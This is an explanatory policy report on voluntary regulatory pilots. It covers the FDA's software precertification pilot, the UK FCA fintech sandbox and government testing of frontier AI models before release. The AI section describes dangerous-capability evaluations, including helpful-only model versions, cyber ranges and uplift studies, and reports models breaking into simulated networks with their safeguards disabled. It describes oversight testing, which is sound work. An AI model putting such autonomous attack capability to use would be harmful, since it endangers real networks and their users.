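# Lessons from voluntary regulatory pilots for testing frontier AI models before release

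## What is a voluntary regulatory pilot, and what does testing a frontier model before release involve?

A voluntary regulatory pilot is a temporary scheme in which firms volunteer for a new form of oversight so that a government agency can try it out. American and British regulators have run such pilots for factories, financial services and medical software, often because they suspected that their ordinary rules suited new products or methods poorly. Governments now rely on a similar arrangement for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Developers let government scientists test these models for dangerous abilities, in many cases before releasing them.

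In the United States, this testing is formally voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed in June 2026, allows developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The order gives no agency the power to require a license. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned Congress that testing would have gaps in coverage if major developers declined to participate. It also noted that the administration had required one developer, Anthropic, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

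### Judging a firm, a product or a site

Precertification means judging a company's processes and record in advance, so that its individual products need less review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried this with nine makers of medical software between 2017 and 2022, as it describes in its *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*.

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product on real users under a regulator's supervision, with limits and sometimes with relief from rules. One firm in the British sandbox sent pounds to South Africa through a digital currency. In many such trials, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British finance, required firms to promise to refund any lost money in full, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017).

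An agency can also negotiate rules for a single site, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did in a program called Project XL. In *Project XL Site-specific Rulemaking for OSi Specialties, Inc., Sistersville, WV*, the EPA postponed applying an air-emission standard to two hazardous-waste ponds at a West Virginia chemical plant, on condition that the plant met other requirements written for it.

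These schemes differ in what they judge, and that difference matters more than their labels. *FDA drops PreCert report, new digital health guidances* (2022), from the trade outlet pharmaphorum, described the FDA's idea as certifying companies and their internal processes instead of individual devices and apps. A reviewer of a company checks whether it designs carefully, watches how its products perform and fixes faults quickly, rather than whether a particular app works and whom it might hurt. From this, the reviewer infers that the company's next product will probably be sound too. That inference is attractive when products change every few weeks, because a regulator who approved version one may know little about version nine. It fails when a careful company makes a bad product anyway, or moves into a field where its good record no longer predicts much.

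Government testing of AI models is product-level review, in which testers examine a particular model and learn about the company behind it only in passing.

### What testers measure in a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Most are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Recent ones also write software, use other programs and act as "agents" that carry out long tasks with little human direction.

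Nobody has defined "frontier model" exactly. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests these models, said it chose models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, with the computing power used to train them as a rough guide. It acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems. The American order uses a narrower category, "covered frontier models", for those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, and not a civilian regulator, decides which models qualify.

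A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Pre-deployment testing means running these evaluations before the developer releases the model to customers or the public. They measure what the model could do for someone who tries hard to misuse it. They don't measure how many people would try or whether the developer's safeguards would stop them. UK AISI tests safeguards separately.

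Testers start with a route to harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and ask which of the necessary skills a model could supply. Because they cannot rehearse the harm itself, they often substitute a safer task that draws on similar skills. They then have to show that the substitute is a fair one.

### How an evaluation runs

AISI does much of the work before it receives a model, because the developer may be about to release it by then. AISI writes the tasks, scoring rules and a draft of the report beforehand, and has reviewers approve them.

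The developer then provides access to the model. The public version will refuse many dangerous requests, so testing only that version would measure the refusals along with the ability. UK AISI therefore asks for a "helpful-only" version as well, which the developer has not trained to refuse. It also wants to switch off other safeguards, train the model further on relevant material, and talk with the engineers who know the model best.

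The tasks vary widely in cost and realism. Sets of questions that a computer can mark are among the cheapest. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a larger exercise in which the model must work through a simulated network step by step. Testers also hire specialists to probe a model by hand, which they call red-teaming. The most direct method is the human uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others use existing tools such as internet search. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes one such comparison, in which non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet.

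A model's score depends partly on how well testers draw out its abilities, a process they call elicitation. They try different prompts, give the model software tools and let it make repeated attempts. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Testers can also make a model look stronger than it is if they tune their methods on the same tasks they later use for the score, so UK AISI keeps the tuning and scoring tasks separate.

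Scoring is easy in a capture-the-flag exercise, where the model either finds the flag or does not. Open-ended answers need a marking guide, which experts write and a second language model usually applies. The testers then check that model's marks against those of human experts.

A model's raw score is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as how people score on the same questions. On UK AISI's open-ended biology questions, experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38%, and by 2025 the best models had beaten that baseline by up to 60% in relative terms.

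The institute measures a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, it estimated the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, this was 16 minutes, with a fixed limit on how much text the model could process per task. In February 2026 the institute had estimated that this task length was doubling every 4.7 months among the leading models. At that rate, 16 minutes would become about an hour and a half within a year.

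These numbers are less certain than they look because the institute had timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. By May, the two newest models were solving nearly all of its longest tasks, even under the processing limit, so the institute could no longer tell how far their abilities extended and built harder tests. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards off. An earlier OpenAI model had failed every time.

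The other comparison is with a threshold, a level of ability that someone has declared in advance to be dangerous enough to call for action. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and building working attacks on them, with no person involved. People can still disagree about whether a model has reached such a threshold, because a simulated network is only a stand-in for the real systems in the definition.

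In 2024, UK AISI planned to begin with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including checks and reporting, and to move on to slower work by human experts if the first results looked worrying. The most thorough tier could take several weeks. The results apply only to the version tested. In the spring of 2026, for example, AISI received a later version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, which completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before.

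A good test result does not certify that a model is safe. In the *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the British government wrote that the institute is not a regulator, does not designate any system as "safe" and is not responsible for developers' release decisions.

### Three questions to ask of any pilot

The same three questions help explain how well a pilot works with organisations as different as a chemical plant, a payments start-up and an AI laboratory.

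To join a voluntary pilot, a firm needs a participation incentive, meaning something that makes it better off joining than staying out. The West Virginia plant could postpone a large capital expense. A start-up in the British sandbox could get a quicker route to official authorization, which reassured investors. A firm can also join because it fears worse treatment if it refuses.

An agency's legal options depend largely on whether the law requires firms to get its approval before selling a product. If it does, the agency can offer faster approval or lighter terms in exchange for a firm's participation. The FCA did this by granting start-ups a restricted authorization that covered only their tests. Such an agency still cannot relax the requirements beyond what the statute permits, even if the firm is willing. An agency without approval power has to offer something else, such as expertise,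 or rely on powers that Congress or Parliament gave it for other purposes. Executive Order 14409 does not create an approval requirement for AI models.

Regulators face information asymmetry, meaning that a firm knows things about its product or conduct that they do not. An AI developer knows how its model was trained, how it performed in internal tests, and which techniques bring out its best performance. A voluntary pilot may narrow that gap, but the developer usually has a say in what it shares.

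The agency also sees only the firms that volunteer. These firms tend to differ from those that don't, and this self-selection can make a scheme look more effective than it is. If the safest companies are the ones that sign up, members will have better safety records than non-members even if the scheme has no effect.

### Four meanings of success

People may mean different things when they call a pilot a success. As early as 1997, in *Regulatory Reinvention (XL) Pilot Projects*, the EPA separated whether a project met its own goals from how to apply its lessons to the wider system. When comparing pilots across industries, it helps to distinguish four meanings of success.

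The first is that firms enrolled. Enrollment is the easiest to count and the least informative, although a pilot can achieve little else without members.

A pilot can also succeed if the agency learns from it. In *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA said its pilot had helped it better understand how companies develop and manage digital health products, though it concluded that the approach was impractical under existing law.

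Improved safety or welfare is harder to establish, because someone has to estimate what would have happened without the pilot. EPA required such an estimate for each XL project. With AI models especially, learning about a risk does not by itself improve safety. If a tester discovers that a model can break into company networks, nobody is safer until the developer strengthens its safeguards or delays release, or defenders repair the networks' weaknesses.

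Last, the pilot may become a lasting program with a legal basis and a budget. This too is a separate achievement, because a legislature can make a pilot permanent or let it lapse regardless of whether it was useful.

A hypothetical example shows how these can differ. Suppose the law requires a food agency to inspect each of a country's 200 dairies twice a year. The agency offers a three-year waiver of one of the two yearly visits to any dairy that sends it continuous readings from temperature sensors. Forty dairies join, twice as many as the agency hoped. Its staff soon notice from the readings that milk warms up on loading docks on Sunday nights, when no inspector has ever visited.

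At the end of the three years, the agency announces that members had 2 contaminated batches in every 10,000, against 6 at the other dairies. Then an analyst checks older records and finds the same rates before the pilot began, because the dairies that volunteered were already cleaner. The waiver runs out, the legislature leaves the law unchanged, and the inspectors go back to two visits a year. The pilot attracted firms and taught the agency something, but it did not improve safety and it did not last. The agency may still move some inspections to Sunday nights, and if that makes milk safer, the pilot's own figures will not show the gain.

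## Why did the FDA's software precertification pilot end without a permanent program?

The FDA closed its precertification pilot in September 2022 because it could not run the full scheme without a new law from Congress. Its tests had also raised doubts about the idea. After five years, the FDA still could not identify a group of products, even low-risk ones, that it was ready to let reach patients based only on an appraisal of the company.

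The pilot was appealing because the law requires many medical devices to pass FDA review before they can be sold. Under a system Congress created in 1976, devices are sorted into three classes by risk. The riskiest need full premarket approval. For many moderate-risk devices, the maker files a "510(k)" submission to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A significant change to the device can require another submission, which suits hardware better than software. In a working model for the pilot, part of its *Software Precertification Program* (2019), the FDA noted that hardware makers change their products every few months to years, while software developers do so every few weeks to months.

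The FDA announced the pilot in July 2017, and more than 100 companies applied, according to Prithviraj and Parikh, two executives of the health-products association DIA. In September the agency picked nine: Apple, Samsung, Fitbit, Verily, Roche, Johnson & Johnson, Tidepool, Phosphorus and Pear Therapeutics. The pilot had attracted enough companies within three months, but enrollment alone doesn't measure its success.

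### The design in four steps

The program would begin with an "excellence appraisal", in which an FDA team would spend two to five days studying how a company designed, tested and maintained software. The team would judge the company on product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and "proactive culture", roughly a habit of looking for problems before users complained. The FDA did not intend this as an audit. Each company would choose its own performance measures, such as the number of old bugs that returned after an update, and a large company could also choose which business units to have appraised.

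Firms that passed would reach one of two levels. Level 1 was for those with sound processes but a short track record, including firms that had never sold a medical device. Level 2 required a proven record of developing and maintaining products.

In the second step, the firm would work out whether its new product needed review. It would use a grid from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, to place the product in one of four risk categories. The FDA would then confirm the choice.

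| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Type IV | Type III | Type II |
| Serious | Type III | Type II | Type I |
| Non-serious | Type II | Type I | Type I |

Software that diagnoses a life-threatening condition is type IV, and software that lists treatment options for a minor condition is type I. Precertified firms at either level could sell type I products without review. Level 2 firms could also skip review for some moderate-risk products that Level 1 firms would have to submit. Minor updates to any type of product would need no review.

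Products that still needed review would get a shorter one. Much of the paperwork in an ordinary submission is meant to show that the firm develops software reliably. The FDA would already know this from the appraisal, so its reviewers could concentrate on the product's clinical data, specific hazards, cybersecurity and label. The FDA considered doing some of this review over a shared screen, with access to the firm's test logs.

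Finally, the firm would track its products after launch and share data with the FDA on how people used the software, whether it worked properly and whether it helped patients. A merger, a move into a new clinical field or a recurring safety problem could trigger a new appraisal.

The FDA insisted that products from precertified firms would have to meet the same legal standard as any others. It would gather some of the evidence earlier, from the company, and some of it later, from real use. This arrangement was attractive to software companies, provided that the FDA had the power to offer it.

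### A legal route that few products could take

The FDA had no clear power to exempt a company from a required submission on the basis of trust. The EPA had faced a similar lack of authority in Project XL two decades earlier. In October 2018, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, Democratic senators on the Senate health committee, wrote to the FDA with questions about the pilot. In *Digital Health Precertification*, Silverman, who once ran the FDA's compliance office for devices, recalled the letter as a rebuke to the agency for exceeding its powers.

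Three months later, the FDA set out its legal basis in a companion part of *Software Precertification Program* (2019). It would run the next phase through an existing route called De Novo classification. The law automatically puts a new type of device in the highest-risk class, however low its risks, because it has no equivalent on the market. In a De Novo request, the maker asks the FDA to move the device to a lower class. If the FDA agrees and chooses the middle class, it also writes requirements for that type of device, called "special controls". Later makers of the same type can then use the simpler 510(k) route, but must also meet the special controls.

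The FDA saw these controls as a way to give parts of the appraisal legal force. A control might require the firm to tell the FDA about changes to practices it had appraised, or to collect data after launch. With the right controls, the firm could make some changes to its software without a new submission.

However, only new types of device qualify for De Novo, which excluded most of the software the pilot was meant to help. Brad Thompson, a lawyer who represents device companies, told the trade outlet MedTech Dive in January 2019 that unprecedented software was "a very small slice" of the field, so the pilot would be of limited interest to the industry. In its final report, the FDA acknowledged that the De Novo restriction and the small number of participants had left it with few devices to study.

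The special controls created a second difficulty because they apply to a type of device, not to a company. If one of the nine firms had won De Novo authorization for a seizure-detection app, with a control based on the firm's appraisal, a start-up outside the pilot would have had to meet that control before selling a similar app. To soften this, the FDA said on its question-and-answer page for the *Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* that outside firms could satisfy such controls with data in an ordinary submission instead of an appraisal. They would still have faced a requirement that came out of an experiment they had not joined. The FDA never imposed such controls during the tests, so the harm remained hypothetical, but it was enough to keep the agency from putting the approach into practice.

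### Nine companies and no power to ask for more

The FDA cited the Paperwork Reduction Act to explain why it limited the pilot to nine members. Under the act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before it sends identical requests for information to ten or more persons, and companies count as persons. An agency can apply for approval to run a larger pilot, but staying at nine avoids that step.

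The pilot's design assumed that well-run companies make better products, but its nine participants could provide little evidence about this. To test the assumption, the FDA also needed badly run companies, and probably few of the firms that volunteer to have their quality examined are badly run. The FDA could still learn a good deal from the participants about how modern software firms work.

The FDA also could not demand anything from participants that the statute did not already require. The firms volunteered a lot of additional information, but the agency struggled to combine it into a method that it could repeat from one company to the next. This was partly because the FDA had let each firm choose its own measures, so that a small developer would not have to imitate a large one, and the results were not comparable.

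In May 2019 the FDA invited other companies to take part as test cases. A commentary in Mondaq's *Software Update* criticized the agency for not publishing even the number or size of the participants. Without that information, outsiders could not judge whether small firms had found the process worthwhile.

### The senators press their case

The FDA replied to the three senators in June 2019. It said that the De Novo process gave it enough authority for the pilot, but that it might need help from Congress to carry out the full program. That autumn, an FDA spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the approach, if it proved effective, "would require new legislation to implement".

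The senators released the reply on October 30 with a second letter, which the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren announced in *Senators Warren, Murray, and Smith Raise Further Questions About the FDA's Oversight* (2019). They still doubted that the FDA had the authority to run even the pilot, and that the proposed system could protect the public. Their 18 questions included whether Congress had meant the De Novo route to support a pilot that would fundamentally change how the FDA reviews devices, and why the FDA treated the firms' performance indicators as confidential, which exempted them from freedom-of-information requests.

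Companies share more data when they know that competitors will not see it, but if the data stay secret, nobody outside the FDA can check whether precertified firms deserve their status.

The senators worried mainly about patients, but Thompson remarked that many of their concerns matched those of industry. AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, had told the FDA in March 2019 that the program might never reach its potential without legislation. A company deciding whether to reorganize its development process around precertification had good reason to care about the program's legal basis, since a program without one might not last. Thompson also thought the FDA had avoided the question of why firms with little or no experience of medical devices should be eligible.

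### What did participants gain?

The FDA originally planned to give participating companies a concrete outcome. Its *Software Precertification Program Model* scheduled a step for determining each firm's precertification status. By 2019 the FDA had dropped this step. It told participants that it would not give them a stamp of precertification during the tests or authorize any product through the pilot.

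Every product still went through ordinary review. The test plan for *Software Precertification Program* (2019) called for the company to file a complete traditional submission and for FDA staff to build a "mock" package from it, containing only what a streamlined review would use. A separate team reviewed the mock package and could request specific missing documents. The FDA then made its official decision on the traditional submission.

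This was a sensible way to protect patients, because a mistake in the experimental review could not put a bad product on the market, but it saved participants no time. Prithviraj and Parikh relayed the FDA's assurance that the parallel reviews would add no burden for developers. That was fair about the mock package, but companies also had to prepare for the appraisal and then spend three or four days on it with at least five FDA specialists.

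Muoio reported in *FDA soliciting new volunteers to test drive its experimental Pre-Cert Program* that the additional volunteers the FDA sought in 2019 would not earn precertification either. An expert quoted in Medtech Insight's *Testing The Limits* said the test plan added burdens for companies without real benefits.

The remaining incentives for participants were the chance to help shape rules that might later govern them and several days of conversation with the officials who reviewed their products. Apple or Roche could easily spare the staff for that, but a start-up with one regulatory specialist had less reason to volunteer. According to the Mondaq commentary, small companies said they feared the appraisal would take as much work as the ordinary route, or more.

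*FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022) also raised a longer-term concern that a system based on appraisals could put newcomers at a disadvantage, because established companies have more data to show that they are well run. The FDA had created Level 1 with newcomers in mind, but it never awarded either of the program's two levels.

### What the tests found

In the first test, FDA staff took applications that the agency had already reviewed and cut them down to the parts that a streamlined review would include. They added a mock appraisal summary they had written from public comments and visits to pilot companies. In mid-2019 the FDA reported that reviewers could generally reach a decision from this material and that the test had met its objectives.

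The final report was less favorable. The FDA now thought an appraisal could work either as a short statement that the company was precertified, which reviewers would accept without further inquiry, or as a detailed report for them to study alongside the product. A medium-length summary was the worst option because it raised more questions than it answered, particularly for reviewers who had never seen an appraisal. It left them unable to either accept the company's quality as settled or check it.

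The two workable forms, a short statement and a detailed report, also had problems. In *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, Lenz (2022) observed that companies would welcome the short statement, but that a detailed report might take as much work to write as the documents it replaced. If so, most of the savings depended on the short statement and on reviewers having good reason to trust it.

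The FDA started the precertification pilot without fixed appraisal criteria, to avoid constraining the design too early, and used the first appraisals to work out what the criteria should be. This was reasonable for exploration, but the resulting assessments were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. The FDA concluded that any future program would have to define in advance what it was looking for and use specially trained teams.

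Reviews of new submissions had a related problem. In *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), the FDA reported that the additional documents reviewers needed to match the ordinary process varied from case to case. A streamlined review saves effort only if the agency can tell in advance which documents to leave out.

The FDA collected 250 performance indicators and metrics from the appraisals, earlier visits, a public workshop, comments and published research. It sorted them into nine categories covering complaints, defects, security, data quality, service, how often a firm released updates, how often it had to reverse them, whether older functions still worked after a change, and whether customers activated the product and kept using it. The FDA learned more from watching such indicators over time than from reading a company's written procedures. The better firms could cite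 times when an indicator had led them to change a product.

Most of these measures show whether software works and whether people use it. In 2020 the FDA acknowledged that it had had more trouble finding measures of whether software improves health. A depression app could rarely crash, satisfy its users and have a developer who answers every complaint within a day, without reducing anyone's depression.

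This gap helps explain the FDA's most important conclusion from the pilot, that appraising a company would not be enough to replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity "for all moderate-risk devices". The wording leaves open whether it might be enough for some. The FDA considered product-specific reviews of these matters especially valuable for novel and higher-risk devices. It still thought that appraisals could shorten reviews, since some information about a company's methods applies to all its products. But the agency no longer clearly supported the boldest part of the 2019 design, which allowed a Level 2 firm to launch certain moderate-risk products without review.

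The FDA's finding that appraisals fell short was a judgment by experienced reviewers, not a measured result. Its final report does not say how many products were tested or how often the mock and ordinary reviews agreed. The FDA had also been oddly confident in its test plan. The closing section stated that by the end the agency "will have demonstrated" that the new process met the legal requirements, and did not mention what would follow if it had not. The admission that appraisals fell short is fairly credible because it ran against what the FDA had set out to show.

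### Was the law to blame, or the idea?

The FDA blamed existing law, and in its final report it asked for a new framework to supplement the existing routes to market. Silverman largely agreed but held the agency responsible for winning over companies and patient groups while neglecting Congress, the only body that could grant the authority it needed. Silverman overstated the case in writing that Congress did not know about the pilot, because three senators had been sending the FDA detailed questions since 2018. Silverman's stronger argument is that the FDA was not asking Congress for new authority and Congress was unlikely to offer it unasked.

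Thompson was harsher, telling Al-Faruque that the FDA had wasted years on a program it should have known it lacked the authority to build, and that the industry had cheered when it should have asked questions. He also worried about giving the FDA more authority, because the agency had not spelled out which powers it wanted and he suspected it was after very broad discretion.

The pilot's legal limits are enough to explain why no permanent program followed. Had Congress removed them in 2019, the FDA could have tested ordinary software as well as unprecedented products, limited special rules to the pilot, and given participants a real benefit. A larger and more varied group might even have shown whether good companies reliably make good products. But legislation would not have made the appraisals more precise, and evidence about a company would still not have shown that a particular app helps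 patients. The FDA would probably have ended up with a more modest program than it first proposed, in which appraisals shortened reviews but seldom replaced them.

### What came next

The FDA left further work on the idea partly to the Medical Device Innovation Consortium, a private organization it sponsors. The main legal change that followed also addressed frequent software updates, but in a different way.

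In 2019, during the pilot, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical software that uses machine learning. Under the proposal, a company could describe in advance how it expected a product to change and how it would test each change. If the FDA accepted the plan, the company could make those changes without seeking permission again. Thompson preferred this approach to precertification and told Al-Faruque that the FDA had already authorized several products this way under existing law.

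In December 2022, three months after the pilot ended, Congress gave the FDA express authority to approve such "predetermined change control plans" as part of the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. Each plan covers one product, and the FDA reviews the two together. The company can then update the product quickly, which was much of what it wanted from precertification, and the agency does not have to decide whether the company deserves trust in general. The plans are less helpful to a company that wants to launch an entirely new product.

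In December 2025, the FDA announced another voluntary pilot, Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), for digital health devices. It is linked to a Medicare experiment that pays for technology-supported care of chronic conditions. Selected manufacturers can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorization, while they collect data on how patients fare and share it with the agency. Participants in the precertification pilot had no comparable benefit. TEMPO also needs no new statute, because the FDA is using its discretion over when to enforce the existing one. However, the requirements remain in force, so manufacturers cannot rely on that discretion to stay on the market permanently.

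## Why did the UK's financial sandbox attract firms, and what did it achieve?

The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, could let volunteer firms start trading on a small scale, unlike the FDA in its precertification pilot. Many firms applied, and those that got in probably found it easier to raise money. Nobody has measured whether their customers were any safer.

### How a test works

The FCA opened the sandbox to applications in June 2016. An applicant had to show that it would carry out or support financial business in Britain, that its idea was genuinely new, that consumers stood to benefit, that it needed the sandbox to test the idea, and that it was ready to start. At first the FCA took firms in two cohorts a year, each with six months for testing. It now accepts applications at any time but still groups some firms by subject.

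Each firm gets a case officer, who helps design the test and explains which regulations apply. The FCA also has four legal tools. It has most often used restricted authorization, which caps the volume of business a firm can do. It can also waive one of its own rules for the duration of a test, give individual guidance on how it interprets a rule for a particular product, and issue a no-enforcement-action letter, in which it promises not to pursue the firm over the test as long as the firm keeps to the agreed terms.

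Every firm has to prepare a plan to end the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. The FCA tailors other safeguards to the product. One firm in the early cohorts promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its market value, interest-free. The FCA made the firm hold extra capital in case it had to honor those promises. Another firm's software sent automated financial advice straight to customers, but told them not to act until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. This gave a qualified adviser time to check the advice while still letting the firm test the whole automated process.

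### Why firms applied

The FCA accepted 50 of the 146 firms that applied to the first two cohorts. It reported that by October 2017, 41 of these had tested their products or were doing so. The other nine could not go ahead, some because they failed to find the business partners they needed.

Much of the demand for the sandbox came from the legal requirement that firms be authorized before trading. Without authorization, a start-up could not legally try a new payment app on even ten people. Full authorization would cost far more than such a trial was worth, and the firm would have to describe its finished product before learning what customers wanted. Restricted authorization solved both problems, and the FCA could grant it under its existing powers. Most of the firms that received restricted authorization later obtained full authorization.

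Firms joined the UK's financial sandbox mainly to be sure they were complying with the law and to improve their standing with investors and customers, according to Fahy's *Regulator Reputation and Stakeholder Participation* (2022). The study drew on a questionnaire of 36 British financial technology ("fintech") firms and interviews with 21 senior managers. In a companion study, Fahy's *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* (2022), a third of questionnaire respondents said they wanted to make sure they were within the law, while only half as many wanted a cheaper, easier or quicker authorization.

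These answers suggest that firms had reasons to join beyond trading openness for speed, but the FCA's power to keep firms out of the market still helps explain why they joined. That power is why firms, investors and banks care what the FCA thinks of a product. Several firms told Fahy that potential partners had feared the firms' products were illegal, and that the FCA's willingness to work with the firms had reassured them.

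The FCA also had to persuade firms it was safe to come forward. Many had assumed a regulator would reject anything unfamiliar. Fahy cites Christopher Woolard, a former head of the agency, who said it had struggled to engage fintech firms until it became more approachable. Its staff toured the country and visited start-up incubators. The FCA's duty to promote competition as well as protect consumers made this outreach easier to justify.

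Even in the sandbox, the FCA required firms to meet the conditions for whatever business they wanted to test, and for some kinds of business those conditions were too demanding for a small trial. Start-ups that hoped to underwrite insurance usually could not meet the requirements for an insurer, so some sold policies backed by an established company instead. The FCA also could not make other businesses cooperate. Banks refused accounts to several sandbox firms, particularly those using digital currencies, and some of these firms had to change their tests.

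### Did the sandbox help firms raise money?

At least 40% of the firms that completed tests in the first cohort received investment during or after testing. That figure is weak evidence of the sandbox's effect, because promising start-ups attract investors anyway.

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, tried to isolate the sandbox's effect. They searched PitchBook, a commercial database of investments, for the 118 firms that had entered in five cohorts between 2016 and 2019. After removing large companies and firms with missing information, they followed the remaining 56 quarter by quarter from 2014 to mid-2019.

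Because firms entered the sandbox at different times, the economists could compare, for example, a firm that had just joined in early 2017 with one that would not join until 2018. The FCA eventually accepted both, so the comparison avoids the obvious difference between firms it would choose and firms it would not. The economists also adjusted for each firm's fixed characteristics and for changes that affected all the firms at once.

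Firms that entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital than those still waiting to enter. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points. The average chance was 6.1%, which makes this the "50% increase" for which the study is best known. If each quarter were independent, the chance of raising money over a year would rise from roughly 22% to about 32%.

The 15% figure is harder to interpret. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of the quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the economists added 1 to every amount before taking logs. The resulting percentage depends partly on whether they counted the money in dollars or millions of dollars. The change in the chance of raising any money does not depend on the unit.

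In a second comparison, Cornelli and colleagues matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never joined, and got almost the same result. The extra fundraising began soon after entry and faded within about two years. The economists concluded that acceptance worked as a stamp of approval for investors, because younger and smaller firms gained more and participants attracted more first-time and foreign investors, who would know least about them. They also concluded that the case officers' guidance lowered firms' legal costs, because firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less.

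The timing of entry leaves some doubt about whether the sandbox itself helped firms raise money. The FCA admitted only firms that were ready to test, and those firms may also have been ready to seek investment. The study found no sign that firms were already raising more before they entered, but they could still have become ready for both at the same time.

The published version of *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) also found that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and filed more patents. This suggests that the money went into real businesses, although a company can survive on its investors' cash for some time without a good product.

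### A study that found no boost

In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (2022), Oxford economists Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan reached a less flattering conclusion about what participants gained. They distinguished two reasons sandbox firms might do better than others: screening, in which better firms apply and the FCA picks the best of them, and momentum, in which firms improve after taking part.

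Economists paired each sandbox firm with a randomly chosen high-growth start-up founded in the same industry and year. Sandbox firms had about 22 employees on average, compared with 11 at the other firms. They also raised money in 17.4% of quarters, compared with 12.8% for the others, but their rate fell from 19.6% before entry to 16.2% afterwards. After adjusting for industry, date and other factors, the economists found no significant change in firms' fundraising or size after entry. This suggested that the sandbox had selected firms that were already stronger, though the evidence for that was also mixed, because sandbox firms did not have significantly more assets than their matches.

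The larger benefit seemed to go to other companies. When a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of the industry's existing start-ups raised money after a year. The economists suggest that newcomers copy what the regulator has accepted. In their example, a crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through online tutorials and quizzes, so a later platform could expect the FCA to accept the same thing.

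This spillover is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for screening. The economists tested the link at nine points in time for each outcome, so one or two apparent effects could be due to chance. The FCA may also have admitted firms from industries that were about to grow anyway.

The two studies conflict only on whether the same firm found it easier to raise money after entering the sandbox than before, and even that conflict is weaker than it looks. Hellmann and colleagues had only 38 sandbox firms for this comparison. Their main estimate is that the quarterly chance of raising money fell by 1.4 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. The 3.1-point rise in the other study is well within that range, so their result does not rule out a boost.

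Differences in method could account for the rest. The Oxford study followed firms for up to three years after entry, which would dilute an effect that fades after two. It also handled firms' characteristics differently in its equations, which the paper suggests might explain part of the gap. And if the sandbox did help rivals in the same industry, comparing participants with those rivals would understate the participants' gains. The most likely reading of both studies is that the sandbox admitted better firms than average and gave them a modest, temporary advantage with investors.

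### What firms complained about

Most participants liked the sandbox, but many found it harder than they expected. *FCA's regulatory sandbox process brings benefits and challenges to participating firms* (Deloitte, 2018) describes a survey that the consultancy ran with Innovate Finance, a trade body. Most firms found the authorization process daunting, especially those new to financial regulation. Start-ups had trouble finding customers willing to take part in a test, and opening a business bank account caused delays. Some firms were unsure when they had left the sandbox because the process had no clear final step.

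Fahy interviewed 15 participating firms and 6 others. Some firms had taken "safe space" to mean they could test without authorization, and were disappointed to learn that the FCA could not exempt them from British or European law, or from the privacy and tax rules that other agencies enforced. Several thought the sandbox was no faster or easier than applying in the ordinary way, whereas the FCA claimed, based on firms' feedback, that the sandbox had cut the time and cost of reaching the market. Both accounts may be true of different firms, since a company with an unusual product had more to gain from a case officer than one with a familiar product.

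A few firms instead had products that no clear rules covered, and they wanted a definite statement of what the law required rather than freedom from regulation. Case officers seldom gave one. Usually the firm had to propose how it would comply, and the officer indicated whether it could proceed.

Fahy warned that this arrangement lets firms write the first draft of their own compliance standards, which may then suit the firms better than the public. Small tests can also give a regulator too much confidence, because their customers and products may not represent the wider market. Firms did not have to explain publicly why a test failed, so other companies could learn only from the successes, which limits the spillover that the Oxford economists describe.

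### Funding is not a measure of safety

A rise in funding does not show that consumers are better off, because investors look for companies that will make money, and a costly loan that traps its borrowers can be an excellent investment. Cornelli and colleagues wrote that it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or on financial stability. Five years later, Allen (2025) found in *Regulatory Sandboxes* that the evidence still showed benefits only for the firms that took part.

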